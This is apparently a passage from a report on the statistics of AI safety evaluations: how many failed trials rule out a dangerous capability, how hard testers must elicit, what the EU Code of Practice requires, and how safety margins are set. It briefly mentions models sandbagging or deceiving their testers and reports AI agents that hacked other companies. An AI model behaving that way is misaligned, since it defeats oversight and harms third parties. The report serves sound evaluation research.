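
*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

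Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Twenty failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of almost 14%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were at the limit or above, testers would see such a clean run at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance would depend on a prior probability, as in the last example.

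Drug regulators use the same formula, the "rule of three", when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects as well as how many patients they studied, but the formula accounts only for the number of patients.

Kaur applied the formula to eight widely used AI safety benchmarks, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Seven have enough prompts to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark.

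### Rare successes and persistent attackers

An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of working. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The table gives the same calculation for clean runs of different lengths.

| Test attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance at that rate of a success in 1,000 attempts |
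|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of ever succeeding, testers need to run about 58 attempts, all of which fail, for every attempt the attacker can make. AISI's long hacking attempts averaged about $10 each. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost an attacker about $10,000, and the matching tests would cost nearly $600,000. The novice in the template by Goemans and colleagues has a budget of $1,000 and could afford only about 100 attempts.

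The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is usually harder in biology than in hacking. Someone with 1,000 candidate protocols for growing a pathogen, one of which is correct, would have to test them in a laboratory. Without a way to check them, they would have a 0.1% chance of picking the right one.

The 63% figure assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 0.1% could also mean that the model always breaks one system in a thousand and never breaks the others. In that case, an attacker who is willing to break any system can search for the weak one, but an attacker with a single target gains nothing by trying again. Safety cases should therefore report the results for each task as well as the average.

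### A statistical test for absence

Most experiments assume there is no effect unless the data show otherwise. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the opposite assumption in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They set a safety threshold, *p*₀, and work out when *k* successes in *n* independent trials justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it. The test is one-sided because only a rate that is too high matters. A developer who runs too few trials fails to establish safety, whereas in the usual kind of test a small sample makes it easier to report finding nothing.

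The zero-success bound is the simplest case, but a model whose true success rate is well below the threshold can still fail the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's power curves are designed to show this problem. If the threshold is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.1%, the model gets through 299 trials without a success only 74% of the time. A test of 473 trials that allows one success gives the same protection against dangerous models, and this model passes it 92% of the time.

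A developer who tolerates a success in testing can no longer claim that "the model cannot do this", only that "the model does this less often than *p*₀". In one of Kaur's calculations, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five. But that answer also proves that the model can produce one. A developer who relies on the weaker claim has to explain why rare successes are harmless, which depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

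Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing. After each trial, testers compare how probable the results so far would be under a dangerous success rate and under a safe one, and they stop when the ratio strongly favors either one. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Under any procedure, ruling out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence takes at least 299 trials without a success, so the saving has to come from the longer tests that allow for some successes.

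A developer who tests for many capabilities has more chances to make a mistake. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities and each test had a 5% chance of missing one, the chance of wrongly reporting at least one as absent would be about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of ten capabilities would need 528 clean trials at the 1% threshold. The Simes correction ranks the results and is less strict. These corrections matter most when a developer makes a separate claim about each capability. If the developer releases the model only when all ten results are negative, a dangerous model would be released only if the tests missed every dangerous capability it had.

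Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their methods to published data and conclude that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered, meaning they rest on too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract does not name the evaluations.

### Two biological studies with weak negative results

A test with too few participants can miss a real effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about making biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant,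 but OpenAI acknowledged that with so few people the study could detect only very large effects.

The result also depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Walsh (2024) notes that without it the increase would have been statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the correction and to the use of groups of only 25 people. OpenAI's test started from the assumption that GPT-4 gave no help, so the correction made it harder to report a danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test starts from the opposite assumption, so a correction would make it harder to report safety.

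*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 with access to AI models, four (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

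Hong and colleagues learned more from the failures by recording how far each person progressed. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains how to conclude from such data that there is no meaningful effect. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the results exclude it. The laboratory trial supports a safety case that depends on AI not tripling a novice's chance of success, at least for those tasks and models, but it is inconclusive if the case depends on AI not doubling that chance.

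### The limits of testing in other safety-critical software

Engineers met the problem of proving a very low rate decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They calculated what an observer should believe after software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

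*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To establish an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, someone would have to observe the software running without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The formula also applies to capability tests if we count attempts instead of hours. After 2,995 failed attempts, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in another 1,000 is 25%. The earlier figure of 63% was higher because it was based on the highest success rate not ruled out, while this one averages over all possible rates. Littlewood and Strigini found that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten, and under either approach a few thousand tests can't support a one-in-a-billion claim.

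Their observer assumes that the software will fail eventually, but a model may lack a capability altogether. An evaluator can therefore reasonably give some probability to a success rate of exactly zero, as in the worked example, where the chance that the capability was absent was set at 70%. That makes the conclusion more favourable, but the improvement comes from the prior belief, which the developer has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software. An observer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test began.

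A developer's good record might be evidence that its next finding of inability will be correct. If a method has worked in all of *n* past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working in the next. So a developer whose last ten findings of inability were all correct would have about a 92% chance of being right again. Even that assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that someone has checked the old findings.

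Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. They preferred to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so further protection had to come from elsewhere. Failed tests alone would also fall far short of establishing the one-in-ten-million annual limit that Buhl and colleagues offer as an example for AI.

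### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The zero-success bound treats every failure alike, but testers can learn more if they know how close each attempt came to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this idea to predict behaviour that never appears in a small test but may appear when people use a model far more often.

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each query has its own probability, often tiny, of producing a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

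1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities on a small set of queries and plotted the ten highest on a scale where the highest values should fall roughly on a straight line. They then extended the line to estimate the highest probabilities in a much larger set.

They tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the single most dangerous query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But some forecasts were far off. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50 for the single most dangerous query, and about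 20 for the overall chance of seeing a specific harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 test queries.

The method improves on counting failures, but it covers only part of what an inability argument needs. Jones and colleagues mostly forecast how often a model would give an answer that its training had taught it to withhold, which is a matter of propensity, not ability. Their method also needs probabilities above zero to extrapolate from. If a model fails every attempt at a long hacking task, testers may have no trend to extend unless they can score partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their volunteers. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but a real attacker would change approach after each failure.

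### What more trials cannot repair

These calculations cover only the tasks and elicitation methods that the testers sampled. If 3,000 attempts use a harness that discards the model's reasoning, the resulting bound applies only to the model in that harness. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking test conditions to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the rate in real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore lists upper bounds on capability among the things that evaluations cannot establish. A developer can leave a margin for methods outside the sample, but the sample does not determine how large that margin should be.

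The trials may also be less independent than they look. Testers often write many versions of the same task, and a model that fails one version tends to fail the others for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group of similar tasks and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 attempts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. In Kaur's terms, an expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run a single trial. A second trial would require a different operator to start from scratch.

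Whole evaluations can share a blind spot in the same way. In the earlier example, if the model failed two independent tests that each had a 40% chance of revealing the capability, the probability that it has the capability would fall from 30% to 13%. If the second test could find only what the first would have found, the first failure would lower the probability to 20% and the second would not change it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this objection to a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's argument about covert behaviour, because two of the case's claims rest on the same method of proxy evaluation. The paper also notes that the human baselines are noisy, and that the comparison between model and human reverses on two of the five tasks.

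Finally, the test may be a poor proxy for the danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a statistically clear effect, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on completing laboratory work. The results are compatible because answering questions about a procedure and carrying it out are different skills. But safety cases built on these two proxies could reach opposite conclusions, and recruiting more volunteers for either study would not show which task better represents the danger.

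## How much elicitation effort does the argument need?

Running more trials cannot make up for weak elicitation, so an inability argument also needs a standard for how hard testers should try. The usual standard is that testers must get at least as much out of the model as anyone who might later misuse it. They don't have to find the model's limit, because attackers can't use abilities they can't elicit.

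### Standing in for the attacker

Evaluators elicit capabilities to put an upper bound on two things. The first is what people could do with a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Setting this bound is mostly a matter of comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attacker's. The second is what the model might do by itself after release, when it may encounter situations that bring out behaviour the tests did not. This bound has to allow for sandbagging, which calls for different methods.

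Suppose a developer hires 100 people to work full-time as a red team. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try to use the model, and each team member is probably more skilled than those terrorists. If the team can't get the model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist probably can't either.

The same red team cannot stand in for all machine learning researchers, who are far more numerous and will keep inventing elicitation methods for years. A lone attacker can read what they publish, but so can the red team, which stays ahead as long as it keeps retesting with the new methods. A developer can therefore treat a long deployment as a series of short ones, repeating the tests as methods improve and restricting the model if the results get worse. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall a model that has been stolen or published.

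The comparison becomes harder when there are many attackers. Ten testers working for 20 days put in 200 person-days, while one attacker working alone for six weeks puts in about 30. A thousand such attackers put in 30,000. Each is still weaker than the team, but the safety claim has to hold against the most skilled and the luckiest of them. If they share what they learn, they begin to build on each other's work as a research community does.

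Attackers also vary in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power available to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers have to match them on all three. A team of software engineers may be much better than a rogue microbiologist at fine-tuning a model, but worse at noticing which of its answers about laboratory work are right.

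### The advantages evaluators can have

Testers don't need to be more talented than every attacker if they have better access to the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a developer may be able to justify its elicitation as sufficient for assessing misuse, but may have to give evaluators advantages the public lacks. In their example, evaluators can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while users reach it only through a monitored service.

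A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous requests. Testers who use one don't spend time getting around refusals, and they avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability. An attacker with the public version has to get past the refusals first. Fine-tuning lets testers train the model on the task itself, which most users of a commercial service cannot do freely. METR had only limited fine-tuning access in its GPT-4 experiment.

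A larger budget also helps elicitation. A developer can allow far more tokens per attempt than a novice could pay for, run many attempts in parallel, and repeat any that a software fault spoiled. It can also show evaluators the model's private reasoning and the results of earlier tests.

These advantages protect against attackers who lack them, but they protect much less once a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. For this reason, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for dangerous tasks before publishing their weights. A team with good access may also waste it if it has only a week and little experience.

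### METR's procedure

In 2024 METR published guidelines that turn the comparative standard into a procedure. Evaluators estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without carrying out all of that improvement themselves. They do some basic elicitation, look at why the model still fails, and give it credit where somebody else could easily fix the problem.

The evaluators start by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They give it the best software they have. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason before it acts, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks whose record is too long for it to read at once. If there are several versions of the model or the software, the evaluators use the one that performs best. A model that handles the basics noticeably worse than its predecessors needs more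 work before testing continues.

They then divide the tasks into a development set, on which they may try any improvement, and a test set, which they keep for the final score. They sort the failures on both sets into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Work on the development set | Scoring on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works for almost any task | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
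| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Make an honest attempt to improve the model or its software | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the most important types, or decide to patch them | Count it as a failure, unless the evaluators decided to patch that type |

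Counting a spurious failure as a success may overestimate the model, but in an inability argument that is safer than underestimating it. Evaluators could make a model look weak by calling too many of its failures real, so METR gives some tests for telling the two kinds apart. If a failure is spurious and comes from a bad habit, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct it. The model should also err in the same direction each time. For example, a model that always assumes the task is easier than it looks has a habit that training can remove, whereas one that misjudges difficulty in both directions may have a real limitation.

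Evaluators stop working on the development set once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the other major types of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing as old ones are resolved, they may also stop after dealing with the five most important.

METR lists warning signs to look for in the results:

- The model does badly even on easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
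- Scores on a single task jump about, as in 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- The model does much better on the development set than on the test set, so the evaluators may have fitted their software to particular tasks.
- The score falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs. METR treats this as evidence that they are gaming the test.

The evaluators should also run the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know, much like Kaur's positive control. They read every test run that fell short of the best score and record why the model failed, so that a third party can check these reasons against the transcripts. They also sign two declarations, one that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do significantly better, and another that any safety margin they used is large enough.

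The first declaration puts the comparative standard into a signed statement. It covers only what the evaluators know, so a team that hardly looked for improvements could sign it honestly. Without later checks, the declaration is only about as reliable as the team's search was thorough. METR's remedy is to have a second team try to beat the result afterwards, and to compare the model's later performance with the projection.

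Whether evaluators class a failure as real or spurious also depends on what looks fixable at the time. One of METR's examples of a real failure is a model's difficulty compressing what it has learned on a long task into its context window. By 2026 OpenAI's products handled this with compaction, so an evaluator who met the problem now would probably call it spurious. A negative result can therefore go out of date even if everyone followed the procedure correctly.

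METR acknowledged that it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method or shown experimentally that the three kinds of failure behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR (2025) published an example of a company safety framework, based largely on the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. This requirement is broader than the 2024 procedure and leaves more to the developer's judgement.

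### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how companies can meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They have to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by adjusting computation and tools, fine-tuning the model and refining the prompts.

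At a minimum, the company must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in its risk scenarios, which is the comparative standard almost word for word. The other minimum requirement is to match how it expects people to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. If its products preserve a model's reasoning, a harness that discards it could hardly meet this second requirement.

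The first requirement has a weakness, because the company writes the risk scenarios itself. If its hacking scenarios involve only novices, its elicitation effort only has to match theirs.

The Code also covers the testers' resources. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Their computing budget has to allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They need enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look weaker than it is. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also get adequate access, time and resources, though a company can go without them if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified.

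When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include an "appropriate" safety margin. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements to the model after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code gives no number or formula for calculating it.

Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes:

- how it elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and resources the testers had;
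- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- why it considers the risks acceptable, with details of the margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The last item suits an inability argument well, since the appearance of a better elicitation method is such a condition. The random samples are also useful, because a regulator who reads five failed attempts may notice that the model never received its instructions properly, which a table of scores would not show.

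One passage in the Code's preamble is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it allows a company to use methods below the state of the art if those methods can "conclusively" rule out a risk. Weak elicitation cannot conclusively rule out a capability, except perhaps in a model so limited that no plausible improvement would matter.

The binding rules are those of the AI Act, and the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A company may decline to sign it and meet its duties under the Act in another way. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, records the Commission's conclusion that the Code is adequate under the Act, but the Code's own terms provide that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

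The AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks.

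Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. That dispute is about containing models rather than eliciting their capabilities, and no regulator has yet publicly settled what "state-of-the-art" elicitation means or how large an "appropriate" margin is.

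### How company practice compares

Some of the reports that companies published in the first half of 2025 fell well below the comparative standard. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research and engineering tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in the company's own tests, so the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

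Anthropic responded that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may be true, since the two set up the tasks differently, but it doesn't support a claim that the model can't do the tasks. If METR's setup gave the model a better chance, METR's score is more relevant, because outsiders have shown that they can get better performance from the model than the developer did.

In the other example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, having given the model a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72. The correction was sensible, because someone using a model for research can usually run it several times and keep the best result. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed only one attempt on tasks of this kind.

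These examples show that two leading companies published figures that someone could more than double with the same model. Critics picked the examples because they looked bad, so they reveal little about how common weak elicitation was, and neither shows that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

A broader comparison appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table in which this non-profit organisation set what eight companies reported about their elicitation beside the EU Code's requirement. Three companies reported something:

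- Anthropic described using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests on biological and similar weapons, and revising its prompts after studying the model's failures.
- OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. It also mentioned helpful-only versions, without specifying which tests it used them in.
- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its hacking tests.

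The entry is "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done unpublished work, but an outsider has no reason to give their negative results any weight. Even the fuller entries, which list techniques and numbers of attempts, don't compare them to what a particular attacker could do.

Companies' written commitments are just as uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company gives reasons to think its elicitation methods are thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. To score highly, the company must explain why its methods give an upper bound on the model's capabilities, with details such as how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

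| Score for matching attackers' elicitation | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Anthropic and Microsoft accept that their tests should match realistic attackers, but give no figures. OpenAI earned the best score in the table by describing several elicitation strategies in some depth, but readers of its GPT-5 report could not tell which techniques it had applied to which tests. The scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues caution that practice may differ.

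The companies did worse on keeping the comparison up to date. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in the outside world, such as the falling cost of elicitation. A test that matches what attackers can do at release will fall behind them if the developer never updates it. Microsoft, whose framework is one of the better ones here, commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for new enhancements.

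### When can testers stop?

A developer might object that this standard can never be met, because someone can always propose another prompt, another tool, a larger token budget or another month of fine-tuning.

The objection holds against the claim that "this model cannot do the task", but it is much weaker against a claim limited to a particular actor, budget and period. For example, a developer might claim that a person without cybersecurity training, who has $1,000, six weeks and ordinary access to the service, could not use the model to break into a certain kind of system during the next six months. Testers can stop once they have had more skill, money and time, and better access, than the claim allows the attacker, provided they also know of no easy improvement.

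Testers may still need to spend more than they are used to before they can stop. An attacker could spend the whole $1,000 on one long attempt. AISI's most expensive hacking attempts cost just under $60 each with a limit of 50 million tokens, so at similar prices $1,000 would buy an attempt of roughly 800 million tokens. To show with 95% confidence that such an attempt succeeds less than 5% of the time, testers would need to run 59 of them without a success, which would cost $59,000 for each kind of target.

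A large developer can afford that, but the cost of testing grows in proportion to the attacker's budget. The same calculation for an attacker with $10 million gives $590 million. Testers can save money if the model's scores level off long before the limit, as they did on the medical benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues studied. If the scores are still rising, the developer has to keep paying for tests or extrapolate. Bounded claims are therefore practical when the attackers are novices or small groups, and much less so when they are states.

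A safety claim limited to actors with certain resources and to a set period covers fewer risks. Showing that a novice with $1,000 would fail doesn't show that a criminal group with $1 million would fail too. The developer has to explain separately why better-funded actors are not a concern, perhaps because they could do the same damage without the model. The claim also expires at the end of the period, so the developer has to test again with the methods that have appeared in the meantime.

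Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers who rely on evaluations be required to publish the assumptions behind them, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and justify each one to outside experts. If a justification was inadequate, development would have to stop. This is much stricter than the EU Code, under which a company first judges the adequacy of its own elicitation and allows for doubts in its safety margin. Disclosure would be useful even without the requirement to stop, because readers who know which attacker the testers had in mind can judge whether the testers did enough to match that attacker.

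Limiting the claim in this way works only for misuse by people. If the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own, testers would have to get close to what Barnett and Thiergart call the "true limit" of its capabilities, because there is no attacker whose skill and budget they could exceed. It is unclear how anyone could show that they had got close enough.

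## How large a margin should cover elicitation nobody has tried?

A developer can allow for untried methods and later improvements by requiring the model to score well below the capability threshold. This distance is the safety margin. METR recommended one in 2024 because a developer may improve a model before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they have stolen the weights.

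A margin may have to cover better elicitation of the tested model, newer models that the developer trains before testing again, and mistakes in the threshold or the proxy tasks. Testers can narrow the elicitation gap by trying harder, and a developer can limit how much capabilities grow between tests by testing more often. Neither helps if the threshold is in the wrong place or the tasks measure the wrong thing.

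### An illustrative calculation

Margins are easiest to work out for a model's time horizon, here the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a margin can be a multiplication:

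projected horizon = *H* × *e* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

*H* is the measured horizon, *e* is the factor by which better elicitation might raise it, *t* is the time until the next test, and *D* is how long horizons take to double. The model passes if the projected horizon is below the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 40 hours, the next test is six months away, and horizons double every four months. Six months of progress would then multiply the horizon by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

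| Measured horizon | Projection with an elicitation factor of 1.5 | Projection with an elicitation factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8.5 hours: passes | 17 hours: passes |
| 6 hours | 25 hours: passes | 51 hours: fails |
| 10 hours | 42 hours: fails | 85 hours: fails |

Doubling the elicitation factor from 1.5 to 3 changes the verdict only for models with measured horizons between 4.7 and 9.4 hours, which pass with the lower factor and fail with the higher one. It doesn't affect the 2-hour model, which is far from the threshold, or the 10-hour model, which already fails with a factor of 1.5.

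The same formula gives the time before an argument expires. The 2-hour model's projected horizon reaches 40 hours after about 15 months with a factor of 1.5, and after about 11 months with a factor of 3. Doubling the allowance for elicitation always shortens this time by one doubling time, here four months.

There is little evidence for choosing *e*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) compared two sets of testing software on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the first set and 6.0 with the second, a ratio of about 1.5, and o3's was 94 minutes with the first and 78 with the second. Both models had significantly higher success rates with the first set. Competent testers can therefore measure horizons that differ by a factor of 1.5 without trying anything new. Larger gains are possible, since AISI found that a bigger token budget lengthened some models' horizons on hacking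 tasks about sevenfold. With a factor of 7, even the 2-hour model's projected horizon would be 39.6 hours.

### Mistakes in the tasks and the threshold

The formula assumes that the measured horizon and the threshold are correct. But when METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and revised or removed some of the originals, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. If the true horizon in the worked example were 55% longer than the measured one, the longest measured horizon that could safely pass with a factor of 1.5 would be 6.1 hours, not 9.4.

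The data are weakest for long tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, describes the key idea of METR's chart as anchoring capability in an external scale. That scale is human working time, so a margin stated in hours also depends on how well human time predicts difficulty for an AI system. Statistical choices matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the estimated horizons by 10 to 15%.

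A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. A model whose horizon is well below a threshold may therefore be fully reliable at some tasks above that threshold. If one of these is the dangerous task, a margin based on the average gives no protection.

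Some testing errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse on messier work. A developer who knows that a test overstates a model's ability can treat the difference as extra margin, but needs evidence that the same difference exists for the dangerous task.

### Multiples of compute and months of enhancement

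Companies have mostly expressed their margins in computing power and calendar time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May 2025, required a full assessment once a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. Either of two changes could trigger it:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky fields improved by as much as training with four times the "effective compute" would improve them. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation.
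- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much these improvements added.

Both figures determine when to test again, and so how much growth a margin has to cover. Anthropic defined the margin as a requirement that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", but gave no number for it. "Widely accessible" covered techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The company also had to make an informal forecast of how far results would rise with more training and elicitation before the next full assessment, and it acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

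The policy also let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shorten the interval when a model was just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. For its thresholds on automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do these was presumably far from replacing a researcher. By January 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, near the middle of that range.

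### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

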